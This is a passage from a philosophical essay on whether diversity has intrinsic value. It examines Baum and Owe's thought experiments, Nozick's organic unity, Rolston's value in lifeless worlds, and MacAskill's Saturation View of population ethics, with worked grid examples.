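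To remove the uncertainty, suppose the choice is between three identical lumps of slag and three that differ in composition, and everyone agrees that no lump has any value alone. Baum and Owe would presumably still choose the different lumps, since they count the diversity of banal objects as intrinsically valuable. Readers who no longer care which set is chosen have reason to suspect that their earlier preference depended on the chance that a blargh was worth having. The made-up names also don't specify how the objects differ, so readers may assume that the differences are important. But the ugly duckling theorem shows that a count of differences means little until someone decides which ones matter.

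The third premise leaves open whether the mixture is better because diversity is good or because repetition is bad. A person can find out which she believes by comparing the three different lumps with an empty capsule. If she is indifferent between the two but thinks three identical lumps would be worse, she dislikes repetition and gives diversity no positive value.

The fourth premise treats a preference as evidence that the objects themselves have value. The philosopher George Sher dismisses claims that social diversity is intrinsically valuable as matters of aesthetic taste. Baum and Owe answer that the same objection would rule out much of moral philosophy, which also relies on intuitions about what is good. They are right that an intuition can be evidence, but the preference for mixed slag is weak, and nobody has surveyed how many people have it. Intuitions against torture are better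 evidence because they are strong and widely shared, and people still have them after the case is carefully described.

Even if the mixture is better, the value might not belong to diversity. *Two Kinds of Organic Unity* distinguishes two ways in which a whole can be worth more than its parts would be separately. Moore thought that the parts keep their own values and the whole has extra value, so the mixed load's extra value would belong to the collection. Christine Korsgaard argues instead that a part can change its value when it joins a whole, so a dombit may be worth more beside a blargh than beside another dombit. Baum and Owe's judgement that each further cup adds less value fits either view.

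### Robbers, sickness and pain

Patrick Shin, a legal scholar, argues that racial diversity has no intrinsic value because it has value only in certain settings, such as education. He finds it absurd to care about the racial diversity of a gang of violent bank robbers, or of their hostages. He thinks it also would not matter among philanthropists who pay for disaster relief.

Baum and Owe think that diversity among the robbers does have some value. If three robbers had to be the only survivors in the universe, and their lives would be equally good either way, Baum and Owe would prefer a racially diverse three. Shin's example could mislead because the hostages' lives matter so much more during a robbery that people would hardly notice a small value in diversity. But Baum and Owe's reply considers the robbers as people with lives to live, so it supports variety among lives more than variety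 in general.

Mathieu Bouville notes that a society could make its prisons more diverse by locking up more women, who are underrepresented there. More stupidity and sickness would also increase diversity in a population that is mostly clever and healthy. The philosopher Sahotra Sarkar makes the same point about adding poor people to a rich population.

Baum and Owe accept that other values can outweigh diversity, and the prison example shows no more than that. They have three further replies about wealth:

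- Poverty is bad mainly because of its effects. Suppose one policy produces two rich families and another produces a rich family and a poor one, and all four families are equally happy. It is no longer obvious that the second policy is worse.
- The examples concern different amounts of one thing, while people who value biodiversity or cultural diversity care about different types.
- On Stirling's definition, a more even balance means more diversity, so unequal wealth might reduce diversity instead of adding to it.

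The last reply depends on what counts as a kind. If the families are the kinds and wealth is what they have more or less of, equal wealth is more balanced. But if "rich family" and "poor family" are the kinds, the second policy has two kinds and the first has one. Distinguishing amounts from types does not resolve the case of sickness either, because malaria, asthma and diabetes are different types of illness. A healthy population that caught a hundred diseases would gain a hundred types.

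Sickness also makes people worse off, so these examples mix a gain in diversity with a loss of welfare. Baum and Owe separate the two with a case in which the capsule must contain three people in excruciating pain, and the only choice is whether they suffer the same type of pain or three different types. Baum and Owe find the choice hard, but tentatively prefer one type. MacAskill's Diverse Hell and Uniform Hell raise the same problem on a much larger scale.

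That answer is hard to combine with their answer about unknown objects. Two simple rules show why. The first adds 0.1 to the total value of the contents for each kind. The second increases the size of the total by 10% for each kind, so a negative total becomes more negative. Each cell gives the score for one kind, then for three kinds.

| Contents of the capsule | Adding a bonus | Multiplying the total |
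|---|---|---|
| Good lives worth 30 in total | 30.1, then 30.3 | 33, then 39 |
| Objects worth nothing | 0.1, then 0.3 | 0, then 0 |
| Lives of pain worth −30 in total | −29.9, then −29.7 | −33, then −39 |

Both rules favour variety among good lives. Adding a bonus also favours variety among worthless objects, but it favours variety among pains as well. Multiplying the total gives a more plausible answer about pain, but it gives no value to variety among worthless objects. Someone who shares Baum and Owe's intuitions about both cases needs a third rule, perhaps a bonus for each kind of good or neutral thing and a penalty for each kind of bad thing. Baum and Owe suggest something like this when they say that the existence of a new type of pain might itself be bad. Such a rule fits all their judgements, but anyone applying it must first decide which things are bad, so it no longer values variety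 regardless of what varies.

### The box that maximises diversity

Another worry is that there can be too much diversity. Katie McShane, an environmental philosopher, imagines a natural world with so many different kinds of things that it has hardly any unity or cohesion. Baum and Owe reply that adding species without limit would damage an ecosystem, which is an instrumental reason to stop. To remove such effects, they imagine a box that takes no effort to use and makes whatever one puts into it as diverse as possible, changing nothing else about it. Would it be good to put in the Amazon rainforest, or all of humanity?

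They are torn between thinking that if diversity is good, more of it should be better, and thinking that a moderate amount may be best, since a painting can be too plain or too messy. They lean towards more, and give three reasons to distrust the preference for moderation. In real life a moderate amount of diversity usually works best, so people may expect the same in a case where it does not apply. The preference may also be aesthetic instead of moral. And people struggle to picture extremely complex things, which may make great diversity seem worse than it is.

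The last reason applies to both intuitions. If people cannot picture what comes out of the box, they have little basis for judging it better. Baum and Owe admit that their intuitions do not settle the matter.

To use the box, Baum and Owe must also say what it should maximise. It might give everyone a shared language and each person a second language of their own. The second languages could be wholly unrelated or form one large family with many branches, and which result is more diverse depends on how diversity is defined. In a collection of 100 objects, the number of types is highest if every object is of a different type, but the collection then has a very uniform pattern, with exactly one object of each type. Baum and Owe prefer about 80 to 90 types, some with more members than others. Similarly, they would remove some of the links in a large network so that its members have different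 numbers of links.

They stress that these preferences are tentative, but they count slightly against Noise, where every piece differs from every other and the overall pattern is the same everywhere.

### How much diversity weighs

Baum and Owe set diversity against other goods by imagining a genie who can rearrange the whole cosmos. They disagree over whether diversity matters only as a tiebreaker or has a small weight of its own, and the answer could decide what kind of universe they ask for.

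Suppose wellbeing is the only other thing of value, and one design for a mind produces more wellbeing from the same resources than any other. The author who uses diversity only to break ties must favor copies of that design everywhere, even if its advantage is slight. If a thousand designs were exactly equal, she could favor using all of them, but exact ties seem unlikely among so many possible designs. The other author could accept, say, a 1% loss of wellbeing in return for a varied universe. Baum and Owe find that diversity has low importance, but they list this among their less certain findings.

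Giving diversity in itself a low weight fits some evidence about what people mourn. Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, observed that if diversity were the only reason to protect species, losing a few from a world with very many would be a small loss, but some environmentalists regard any extinction as serious. Neil Levy applied the argument to cultures by imagining a machine that painlessly turns the members of a disadvantaged minority into members of the majority, with their consent and perhaps to their benefit, until the minority culture is gone. Many people would think something bad had happened, even in a world with plenty of other cultures. Baum and Owe agree, and accept that diversity cannot be the only reason to value a culture.

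People who object to the machine may value that particular culture rather than the number of cultures. *The ethics of species extinctions* cites McShane, who raises a similar doubt about nature by asking whether the intrinsic value belongs to biological variety or to the species and individuals that make it up. If the value belongs to the species and individuals, a person could oppose every extinction without thinking that diversity is good in itself.

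Diversity can still decide how two worlds rank when they are equal in everything else that matters. Noise and Unfelt Invention both have no welfare, so if only welfare and diversity have value, even someone who uses diversity only to break ties must rank them by diversity. Noise ranks higher on a measure that counts different arrangements of matter, but Unfelt Invention probably ranks higher on one that includes patterns and connections, as Baum and Owe prefer.

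### Unity within variety

Leibniz's demand for order has modern successors, which value variety only when something holds the varied parts together. The philosopher Robert Nozick called this organic unity in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). Unlike a heap, an organic unity does something to keep itself going. Nozick held that if two things are equally unified, the one with more diverse parts has more organic unity, and if their parts are equally diverse, the more unified one does. Diverse parts are harder to unify, so more diversity usually means less unity.

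*The Moral Problem and Nozick's Theory of Value* (2021) presents Nozick's case for the value of organic unity as an inference to the best explanation. Critics rate paintings more highly when they unify many forms, colours and themes. Scientists prefer Newton's theory to Kepler's because it brings more phenomena under one account. People also value humans, whose bodies coordinate billions of specialised cells, above worms. Organic unity would explain all three rankings. Nozick did not think it was the only thing of value. He hoped it would account for about 90% of the differences in intrinsic value, and thought even 60% would be a good start.

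As *The Moral Problem and Nozick's Theory of Value* argues, Nozick gives little evidence for his theory. He cites writers on art, science and biology who support him, but he neither surveys those fields nor answers writers who disagree. He also defines organic unity so loosely that it can mean something different in each field. People presumably differ in how much diversity they unify, so the theory might rank some human lives above others, a conclusion the paper calls abhorrent.

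Another explanation for ranking humans above worms is that humans probably have much richer experiences. The two explanations are hard to separate in real animals, because complex nervous systems tend to come with complex bodies. Unfelt Invention separates them. Its machines have a great deal of organic unity, because they are specialised, closely coordinated and able to maintain themselves, but nobody in that world experiences anything. Someone who thinks that world is much worse than Many Lives is attributing most of the difference to consciousness. A follower of Nozick could reply that consciousness unifies things in a special way, by bringing sights, memories and plans together in one point of view. That might put Many Lives ahead, but the machines would still score highly.

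If we add up the organic unity of every life, Copies scores as well as Many Lives, because each life in it is a highly organised whole. If we score the world as a single object, Copies does much worse, because it has very little diversity to unify. Many Lives also needs some unity as a world to score well on this second measure, and a vast number of people who never meet might not have it. Noise scores poorly on both measures.

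Organic unity can also do harm. The more efficiently a prison state unifies its guards, informers, railways and files, the worse it is for the prisoners. Because Nozick allowed other values, he could say that the suffering outweighs the unity, but he would still have to count the state's organisation in its favour.

Environmental philosophers have proposed similar views about nature. *Intrinsic Value, Organic Unity and Environmental Philosophy* bases the value of ecosystems, populations and species on their degree of organic unity. Peter Miller and Gregory Mikkelson defend richness theories, on which ecological systems are valuable for their richness, which includes biodiversity. Baum and Owe place these among the holistic philosophies, which emphasise how closely the parts of nature are connected. They object that such views say little about diversity in general. A formal dining room needs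 a variety of cutlery, but this need gives the variety no intrinsic value unless the dining room has some. If richness requires connected parts, Noise has little richness and Copies not much more. Unfelt Invention could have a lot, unless only living systems count.

### Value on lifeless worlds

The environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston goes furthest in finding value where nobody lives. In *The Preservation of Natural Value in the Solar System* (1986), he argues that crystals, canyons, volcanoes and planets can have "formed integrity". They have recognisable shapes and histories of their own, even though they have no interests. He calls valuing Earth while disvaluing Jupiter "Earth chauvinism". Titan may have ice volcanoes that erupt ammonia and water, and he thinks the rarity of such things is a reason to preserve them.

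This comes close to valuing variety wherever it occurs, but Rolston values some things much more than others. He thinks every rock and cloud has some value because nature made it, but too little to guide decisions. He suggests protecting places distinctive enough to deserve a proper name. He might allow engineers to simulate a nuclear meltdown on one of the Moon's lava plains, but not in the crater Tycho, which has more historical interest. He also accepts that people may value a rock less than a tree, and Mars less than Earth.

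Rolston mainly values the process that produces these things. He says nature "invents diversity" when gravity gathers dust into planets, and when volcanoes and weather then give each planet its own landscape. Chance plays a large part, but he calls this randomness creative, not chaotic. In *Value in Nature and the Nature of Value*, Rolston (1994) finds value "wherever there is positive creativity", whether or not anyone is there to appreciate it. He also says that a stamp collection is not valuable on its own, and that an isolated clod of earth has little value in itself. The blargh, the criftula and the dombit seem more like the stamps than like a planet, because the capsule cuts them off from any process that could have made them or that they could take part in. Rolston may therefore see little value in Baum and Owe's capsule, even though he values lifeless worlds.

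Rolston argues that things can have value without anyone to value them. One of his reasons is that humans arrived very late, and he thinks it arrogant for them to suppose that nothing had value until they did. But pain also arrived late, and few people infer that anything was bad in the way pain is before any creature could suffer. Rolston also argues that it would be foolish to value golden eggs and not the goose that lays them, and a mistake to value the goose only as a means. Someone who thinks that only conscious lives have intrinsic value can agree that a universe able to produce them is precious, and still value its earlier stages only as a means.

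Rolston's word "positive" also needs explaining. He accepts that creativity can be evil once moral beings exist, though he finds it hard to imagine bad creativity among stars and planets. A future full of powerful machines differs from the stars and planets because people can ask whether its inventions are good. Anyone applying his standard to Unfelt Invention would have to decide which creativity is positive, and could not do that by measuring the amount of novelty.

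The table compares these views, assuming that lives go equally well in the three inhabited worlds. Worlds in the same cell are not in any order.

| What counts | Highest | Middle | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare, with diversity to break ties | Many Lives, Strange Lives | Copies | Noise, Unfelt Invention |
| Organic unity or richness of the whole world | Many Lives, Strange Lives, Unfelt Invention | Copies | Noise |
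| Positive creativity | Many Lives, Strange Lives | Copies, Unfelt Invention | Noise |

The last row involves the most guesswork. Rolston calls life and mind a pinnacle of what nature produces, which favours Copies, but he also values continuing invention, and the people in Copies only repeat what others have done. By organic unity, the machines rank above Copies if the unit is the whole world, but the order may reverse if the unit is a life.

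## The Saturation View: variety among good lives

Anyone who values variety only among good things has to say which things are good. On MacAskill's Saturation View, variety adds value only through welfare, so worlds without welfare, such as Noise and Unfelt Invention, have zero value however varied their contents.

MacAskill developed the view with the philosopher Christian Tarsney and published it in April 2026 as a draft for Forethought. Replying to comments in May, he wrote that the criticism would inform a joint paper with Tarsney. He considers the view the most plausible alternative he knows to the total view, on which the best world is the one with the most welfare, but he does not ask anyone to believe the Saturation View outright.

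### Why most theories choose the copies

MacAskill calls his two worlds Variety and Homogeneity. They correspond to Many Lives and Copies, except that everyone in Homogeneity is a copy of the best-off person in Variety. Nearly all theories of population ethics, which compares outcomes with different people in them, accept two principles:

- Pareto: if the same people exist in two worlds, and in one of them everyone is at least as well off and someone is better off, that world is better.
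- Anonymity: if two worlds have the same number of people at each level of welfare, they are equally good.

Suppose Variety contains a painter with a welfare of 10, a sailor with 9 and a teacher with 8. If the sailor and the teacher rise to 10 but keep sailing and teaching, the world becomes better, by Pareto. By Anonymity, this improved world is exactly as good as a world of three identical painters at 10, because both contain three people at 10. The world of three identical painters is therefore better than Variety.

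The total view also ranks Homogeneity above Variety, as does the view that ranks worlds by average welfare. According to Forethought's summary, even egalitarians should prefer Homogeneity, since it is perfectly equal. Someone who prefers Variety can reject the step from three different lives to three painters, which relies on Anonymity. MacAskill has to give up Pareto as well as Anonymity, because people can become more alike as they become better off. He keeps restricted versions of both principles, which apply only when the types of life stay the same.

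Some older theories already let extra people count for less. In *Value and population size*, Hurka (1983) set out principles on which adding people has more value when the population is small than when it is large. *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests* credits him with naming such views "variable value". In *Might Theory X Be a Theory of Diminishing Marginal Value?*, Sider (1991) explains that Hurka drew on the example of endangered species. People go to great lengths to save the last few members of a species just because there are so few.

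That comparison suggests that scarcity within a kind is what matters. But in Sider's account, Hurka scores a world only by its population and average welfare, so Copies and Many Lives tie if they match on both. MacAskill instead lets value diminish separately for each kind of life.

### Four arguments for variety

A future civilisation could create a moment of love or insight more wonderful than anything anyone has experienced so far, but never do so because the same resources could produce a very slightly better moment, which it repeats over and over instead. MacAskill thinks this would be a tremendous loss. His other three arguments are for readers who don't feel the loss, or who feel it but don't trust the feeling.

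One argument concerns choices within a single life. He thinks most people offered an extremely long life would choose a wide range of wonderful experiences over the best one repeated forever, even if they were guaranteed never to be bored. If variety is good within a life, it may be good across lives too. Some utilitarians judge an outcome by asking how good it would be to live through every life in it, which gives them a direct reason to extend the preference for variety across lives.

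MacAskill reports no survey of this choice. Most of the people Oishi and his colleagues asked preferred a happy life to a psychologically rich one, but the options did not include a life that repeats a single moment. People may also want variety because they remember their earlier years and want the later ones to build on them. This reason would not extend to strangers in different galaxies, whose experiences do not build on each other's.

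MacAskill also points to the special value of doing or making something for the first time. Michelangelo's *David* is worth more than its thousandth replica, and the first journey to the South Pole was a greater achievement than the thousandth. Perhaps the first life of its kind is likewise worth more than later copies. But a replica of a statue matters less partly because it lacks the original's history, as a replica of Napoleon's hat would. A copied life goes as well for the person living it as the original did for the first person.

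Finally, MacAskill argues that valuing variety helps solve several old problems in population ethics. This gives the view some support, but other theories of diminishing value help with many of the same problems. Sider describes one that lists people from best off to worst off and divides each person's welfare by a steadily growing number. If the number grows by 1% per person and everyone has a welfare of 10, the total can never exceed 1,010, however many people there are. Sider does not endorse this theory, which has problems of its own. But it avoids the same conclusion about huge, barely happy populations, and it still ranks Homogeneity higher because it depends only on levels of welfare.

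MacAskill can reply that he sets a ceiling because there are only a limited number of kinds of good experience, and a civilisation could in principle come close to realising them all. Nothing comparable explains why Sider's divisor should grow.

### Types, distance, intensity and illumination

The theory can count lives, experiences or satisfied preferences. MacAskill leans towards experiences. Each experience has a level of welfare and a type, which is its qualitative kind apart from that level. The type might include whether the experience is visual or auditory, what emotion it involves and what it represents. The types form a landscape in which more different types are farther apart.

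Scoring a world takes four steps:

1. Each good experience adds intensity to its own type and, to a lesser extent, to nearby types. The higher its welfare, the more it adds.
2. At each point in the landscape, add up the intensity from all the good experiences.
3. Convert intensity into illumination with a saturation function, which rises more and more slowly towards a ceiling of 1.
4. Multiply the illumination at each point by the most value available there, and add up the results across the landscape.

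Bad experiences go through the same steps separately, and in MacAskill's default version their total is subtracted at the end. If I⁺(s) and I⁻(s) are the good and bad intensity at point s, φ is the saturation function and C(s) is the most value available at s, then

value = ∫ C(s) φ(I⁺(s)) ds − ∫ C(s) φ(I⁻(s)) ds

MacAskill compares the landscape to a colour wheel under an array of tiny lamps. Every good experience sends current to the lamps above its own hue and neighbouring hues, but extra current makes an already bright lamp only a little brighter.

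Copies still have value in the Saturation View. An exact copy and a near-copy each add almost as much as the original at first, and both add less as their numbers grow. Bostrom discussed and rejected a different idea in 2006, on which two identical experiences are really one, so the second adds nothing. MacAskill describes an odd consequence of that idea in his reply. Changing the colour of a background object would create a new experience with its full value, so the best future would contain a vast number of lives that differ only trivially.

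### The nine-cell model

MacAskill illustrates the theory with a three-by-three grid. The eight outer cells represent types of experience with substantial welfare, and the centre represents experiences that are barely good or barely bad. An experience of an outer type divides its welfare equally among its own cell and all the cells that touch it, including diagonally. A corner type therefore reaches four cells, and a type in the middle of a side reaches six. Intensity x produces illumination x/(x+1), so an intensity of 1 gives 0.5 and an intensity of 3 gives 0.75.

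Suppose a world has a total welfare of 72, all in one side type. Six cells receive 12 each, so the value is 6 × 12/13, or about 5.54. More lives of the same type cannot raise it to 6, because the other three cells still receive nothing.

Now suppose each of the eight outer types gets 9. A corner cell gets 2.25 from its own type and 1.5 from each of the two side types next to it, for a total of 5.25. The same method gives 9 for each side cell and 15 for the centre. The value is 4 × 5.25/6.25 + 4 × 9/10 + 15/16, or about 7.90.

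| Where the welfare is | Total welfare | Value |
|---|---|---|
| One corner type | 72 | 3.79 |
| One side type | 72 | 5.54 |
| One side type | Any amount | Below 6 |
| Eight outer types equally | 72 | 7.90 |
| Eight outer types equally | 20 | 6.04 |

A varied world with a welfare of 20 is better than a monoculture with any amount of welfare, which puts an enormous weight on variety. MacAskill intends the full theory to be milder, with repetition mattering little until the number of near-copies is huge. He calls this soft saturation. The grid also behaves this way when it contains very little welfare. With a total welfare of 0.72, one side type scores 0.64 and eight equal types score 0.66. He also thinks the real landscape has trillions of trillions of types or more, and that any one type reaches only a tiny part of it.

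Counting experiences also changes the case of Copies, because each life contains many experiences. A commenter on Forethought's newsletter imagines a "master of all trades" whose life includes friendship, romance, sport, scholarship and art. If such a life contained all eight outer types in equal amounts, Copies would score 7.90, the same as Many Lives. In a landscape with trillions of trillions of types, one life could cover very little, so Many Lives would score much higher. The comparison depends on how finely the landscape distinguishes types, and the commenter worries that very fine distinctions would reward collecting permutations.

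### Barely good lives and tiny chances

Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion*, is that for any large population with a very high quality of life, a much larger one would be better even though its members' lives are barely worth living. The total view implies this conclusion. For example, 101 trillion people with a welfare of 0.01 each have more total welfare than 10 billion people with a welfare of 100 each.

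In the grid, barely good experiences light only the centre cell, so their total value stays below 1, however many there are. A varied world of excellent experiences can approach 9. The full theory needs a similar assumption, called low-welfare confinement, that barely good experiences can light less of the landscape than better ones. MacAskill argues that some types of experience have no barely good form. Creative insight, for example, probably can't be only just worth having, though a bike ride can.

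Lives are different, because great joys and great pains can nearly cancel out. Suppose eight people have joys of all eight outer types, worth 72 in total, and pains of a single corner type, worth −71.9. Their joys score 7.90 and their pains −3.79, so their world is worth about 4.11. That is better than a world with 72 units of pure joy of one corner type, although these people have almost no welfare overall. A commenter on the Forethought announcement argues that such lives could be endlessly varied, and that the view would then imply even worse versions of Parfit's conclusion.

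MacAskill accepts that his view implies a version of the conclusion with these "rollercoaster" lives. He does not find it repugnant, and he is commissioning research on whether most people do. He could avoid this implication by counting whole lives and judging rollercoaster lives to be much alike. But counting whole lives would favour helping people with very unusual lives over people with ordinary lives who are worse off and would benefit more.

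Because the score has a ceiling, the view also avoids fanaticism, the willingness to give up a very good outcome for a tiny chance of something vastly better. In the grid, no world can be worth more than 9, so a guaranteed world worth 6 is better than any gamble that has less than a two-thirds chance of success and is worth nothing if it fails.

In a well-known argument for fanaticism, accepting a 0.1% risk of losing everything for ten times as much welfare seems wise. But after 50,000 such trades, the chance of getting anything is about 2 in 10²². MacAskill can say to stop when most of the extra welfare would come from near-duplicates of experiences that already exist in abundance.

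### Who draws the landscape?

The same amount of joy, all of one type, scores 3.79 if that type is in a corner of the map and 5.54 if it is on a side. Only the position differs, so the theory's conclusions depend heavily on who draws the map and how.

By default, MacAskill treats types and distances "just as mathematical structures that generate the axiology we want". Considered moral judgements determine which experiences count as similar, so the landscape captures only "variety worth having". He defends low-welfare confinement the same way, reasoning that if the Repugnant Conclusion is repugnant, whatever diversity barely good lives have is not worth much. He leaves open whether the landscape could instead rest on an independent notion of similarity.

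The Saturation View offers no argument for preferring humanly valued diversity to generic variety. It assumes that preference twice, by giving no value to anything without welfare and by using moral judgement to set the distances. Similarly, the theory's avoidance of the Repugnant Conclusion is weak evidence against that conclusion, because MacAskill built the theory to avoid it.

That does not make the theory empty, since any measure of similarity needs weights from somewhere. But MacAskill could redraw the map whenever it gave an unwelcome ranking. To guard against that, he could fix the distances using small cases, such as how much a violinist's life adds to a world that already has many pianists, and then apply the same distances to cases he had not considered. Plausible results would support the theory. The Cosmos Institute objects to having a fixed map of experiences at all.

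The map also limits how much value human lives could have. In his reply, MacAskill considers a future full of joyful and varied lives that are all human-inspired, with no AI or alien lives. If human-inspired lives occupy only a minority of the landscape, that future achieves only a small fraction of the possible value. In the grid, lives confined to the top row could light only the top two rows, and their value would stay below 6 however varied they were. Many Lives would then fall far short of a world that also included Strange Lives, and only a very narrow range of futures would be among the best.

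But it is hard to see how anyone could know that human-inspired lives occupy such a small share. Moral judgement is little help in deciding how far apart two alien joys are when nobody can imagine either. Researchers might compare the structure of the minds instead, but they would then be measuring generic variety among happy minds. Any figure is a guess until people understand Strange Lives well enough to make the judgement properly.

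### Better for whom?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected in a comment on Forethought's newsletter that changing Homogeneity into Variety makes some people's lives worse and nobody's better. He quoted Bostrom, who thinks the question to ask about a utopia is "How good is it to live in?" rather than how interesting it is to look at.

The grid illustrates his complaint. Suppose eight people each live a different outer type of life, with a welfare of 9. Their world scores 7.90. If they all switch to the same side type and rise to 10, everyone is better off, but the score falls to 5.58. Even if each of them rose to 1,000, the score would stay below 6. With soft saturation, such a fall would happen only in enormous populations, but the people in them would have the same complaint.

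MacAskill replies that anyone who finds value in art, knowledge or nature apart from its benefits to people must also reject Pareto. That is true, but it won't persuade someone who thinks that only benefits to people matter. He also returns to choices within a life. A person who chooses variety makes some moments of her life less good than they could be, but that is no objection to her choice, because her life as a whole is richer. If the boundaries between people are not morally fundamental, the same reasoning applies to a world and the lives in it.

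The weak point in MacAskill's reply is that a person who gives up a better moment gets a richer life in return, but nobody lives all the lives in the world. Another commenter on the newsletter complains that, on this view, a person's wellbeing is good for the sake of the world's collection of pleasures and not for the person's own sake. The reply therefore works only for readers willing to think of humanity as something like one person, and many people who care about welfare are unwilling to do so.

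The same commenter compares a single new pleasure with vast benefits of a familiar kind. In the grid, if one side type already has a welfare of 6,000, another 6,000 adds only 0.003. A pleasure of the type on the opposite side, with a welfare of 0.06, adds about 0.03, ten times as much, because three of the cells it reaches are dark.

Some people may care about variety for its own sake, and on a desire theory of welfare, they would benefit from living in a varied world. MacAskill suggests that variety could then be a moral public good. Each person might choose the same best life for herself, although everyone would prefer a world in which people had agreed to live differently. This answers Thornley for people who care about variety, but it makes variety part of their welfare, whereas the Saturation View gives variety weight even if nobody wants it.

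*The reified referent*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, develops Thornley's objection with two people in sealed rooms who will never learn of each other. In the first world, one person has a massage and the other eats a wonderful meal. In the second, both eat the meal. All these experiences are equally good, so neither person has any reason to prefer either world. The post concludes that only an imaginary observer who looks into both rooms at once could find the first world better. That observer is the "reified referent", someone who doesn't exist but whose preferences count anyway.

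A commenter points out that adding up welfare also requires an outside view, since nobody experiences the total. The post already answers that a sum includes only things people feel, while nobody feels the difference between two people's experiences. But the difference and the total are both facts about those experiences, and neither needs an observer to be true. The example does show that the extra value is not a value for anyone, and Baum and Owe would agree, because they assign it to the group. With only two people and soft saturation, the mixed world would be better by an almost immeasurably small amount.

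### Usefulness, hedging and false friends

If people prefer Variety only because variety is useful, or because they are unsure what is valuable, they do not need the Saturation View. MacAskill discusses both explanations but doubts that they fully account for the preference.

Hedging works like the insurance in the capsule example, except that the uncertainty is about which kinds of experience have value. If someone thinks every kind is equally likely to have value, a mixture has the same expected value as a monoculture, and she will prefer the mixture only if she dislikes risk. If she thinks one kind is slightly more likely to have value than the others, she maximises expected value by producing only that kind.

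In *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, Greaves and Ord study people who weigh moral theories by how likely they think each one is and maximise expected moral value. As the number of lives at stake grows, they increasingly have to side with the total view, or with critical-level views, which count only welfare above a set threshold in each life, even if they think those views are unlikely to be true. For a vast future, handling moral uncertainty this way leads towards monoculture, and could lead someone who mostly believes the Saturation View to act against it.

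Intuitions about suffering can help test whether hedging explains the preference for variety. MacAskill imagines Diverse Hell, where everyone suffers a different torture, and Uniform Hell, where everyone is a copy of the worst-off person in Diverse Hell. Someone who hedges should prefer Diverse Hell, because a mistake about which torture is worst would affect only some of the victims. MacAskill has a weak intuition that Diverse Hell is worse, though he admits it is much less clear than his intuition about good lives. If many people shared it, that would suggest that hedging isn't what makes variety seem important.

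People may also dislike Homogeneity because they doubt that its lives are as good as MacAskill claims. If everyone is a copy of the best-off person in Variety, her friends do not exist. A commenter on the newsletter argues that all the friendships in Homogeneity must be illusions, which would make the lives much worse on a desire or objective list theory.

A reader of MacAskill's reply suggests avoiding this problem by copying whole communities instead of individuals. The friendships would then be real, and the reader does not find endless copies of an improved Earth obviously worse than a more varied universe. Anyone who agrees has reason to suspect that their original preference for variety was partly about friendship. Someone who still objects to a trillionth identical Earth more plausibly values variety itself.

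### Distant lives and an infinite universe

On the Saturation View, how much value a new life adds depends on how many similar lives exist elsewhere. The view therefore violates separability, the principle that people whose lives are the same in two options should not affect which option is better. James Hudson criticised Hurka's approach in *The diminishing marginal value of happy people* (1987). Sider explains Hudson's argument with the example of a hermit who never meets anyone. On some theories, whether it is right to create the hermit depends on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, which seems absurd.

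MacAskill thinks some violation of separability is unavoidable, because nobody can tell whether a life adds variety without knowing which other lives there are. He also thinks the violation in his view is mild, because if the Egyptians' experiences are different enough in kind from the hermit's, they don't affect the value of creating her. And if trillions of exact copies of an Egyptian society had already existed, he thinks it would be natural to take that into account before creating another.

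The remaining problem is that nobody knows what exists in distant galaxies. In the grid, a little more intensity counts about 169 times as much in a dark cell as in one with an intensity of 12. If aliens had filled most of the cells that human lives can reach, almost everything people do would matter much less, and the rare experiences the aliens had missed would matter far more than the rest. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2022) shows that when an unaffected background population is large enough, many theories that don't simply add up welfare agree with ones that do. In the Saturation View, small changes would also add up, but each type would have its own weight, which people could calculate only if they knew about the aliens.

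An infinite universe makes the problem worse. If it is varied enough, every possible type of experience already exists infinitely many times. The whole landscape of experiences is then saturated, so nothing anyone does can make the world better or worse. MacAskill acknowledges that our universe may be like this.

His preferred solution is to measure intensity with hyperreal numbers, which include infinite numbers of different sizes and infinitely small ones. One more good experience then makes the world better by an infinitely small amount, so saving a life again ranks as better than not saving it. The Saturation View also does better than the total view in some infinite worlds. Adding a few varied lives to an infinite monoculture makes a finite improvement, because they add kinds of experience that were missing.

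It is still odd to say that saving a life matters because it makes an infinitely small improvement. Someone who is unsure whether the universe is infinite can avoid relying on that explanation. Her actions make a finite difference if the landscape isn't already full and an infinitely small one if it is, so she can in effect assume that it isn't full when she calculates expected values.

### When suffering saturates

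MacAskill considers suffering the strongest reason to reject his view. Under the default version, 72 units of suffering in the grid score −5.54 if they are all of one side type and −7.90 if they are spread evenly over the eight outer types, so Diverse Hell is worse than Uniform Hell. Some readers find this implausible. He replies that the view can avoid this result if every bad experience lights the whole landscape equally. Both hells would then score −8. But repeating one type of pain could take the score close to −9, while repeating one type of joy could never bring it to 6.

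A worse consequence follows however he sets the map. Suppose the grid contains only 6,000 units of suffering, all of one side type. Adding another 6,000 lowers the score by only 0.003, while creating one barely good life with a welfare of 0.005 raises it by about 0.005. On this view, doing both would therefore be better than doing neither, even though the victims of the second 6,000 units suffer just as much as those of the first.

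To avoid this, MacAskill could let only joys saturate and add up suffering without a limit. But fanaticism would return, because a guaranteed future of enormous suffering could then be better than an almost certain utopia with a minuscule chance of even more suffering. He argues that any theory that limits how bad a world can be will have trouble with suffering if people maximise expected value. Suppose someone thinks the universe is equally likely to be otherwise empty or to already contain enormous suffering. She is offered a gamble that would create one barely good life in the first case and a trillion lives of suffering in the second. On such a theory, she should accept it if the universe in the second case is already near the limit of badness.

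MacAskill would set the limit on badness astronomically low, so that another victim's suffering adds little badness only when there are already astronomical numbers of near-copies. He thinks people's intuitions about such cases may be unreliable. But he also relies on an intuition about astronomical numbers of near-copies when he prefers Variety to Homogeneity. If such intuitions are unreliable, he has less reason to trust that preference. If they are reliable, they count heavily against the view that an additional victim's torture could hardly matter.

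## Value pluralism and the case for many ways of life

MacAskill derives the value of variety from a single good, welfare, but others reach a similar conclusion by starting from many goods. Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic goods, none reducible to another. Friendship, knowledge and liberty, for example, might each be worth having for its own sake, rather than as a means to something else, such as pleasure.

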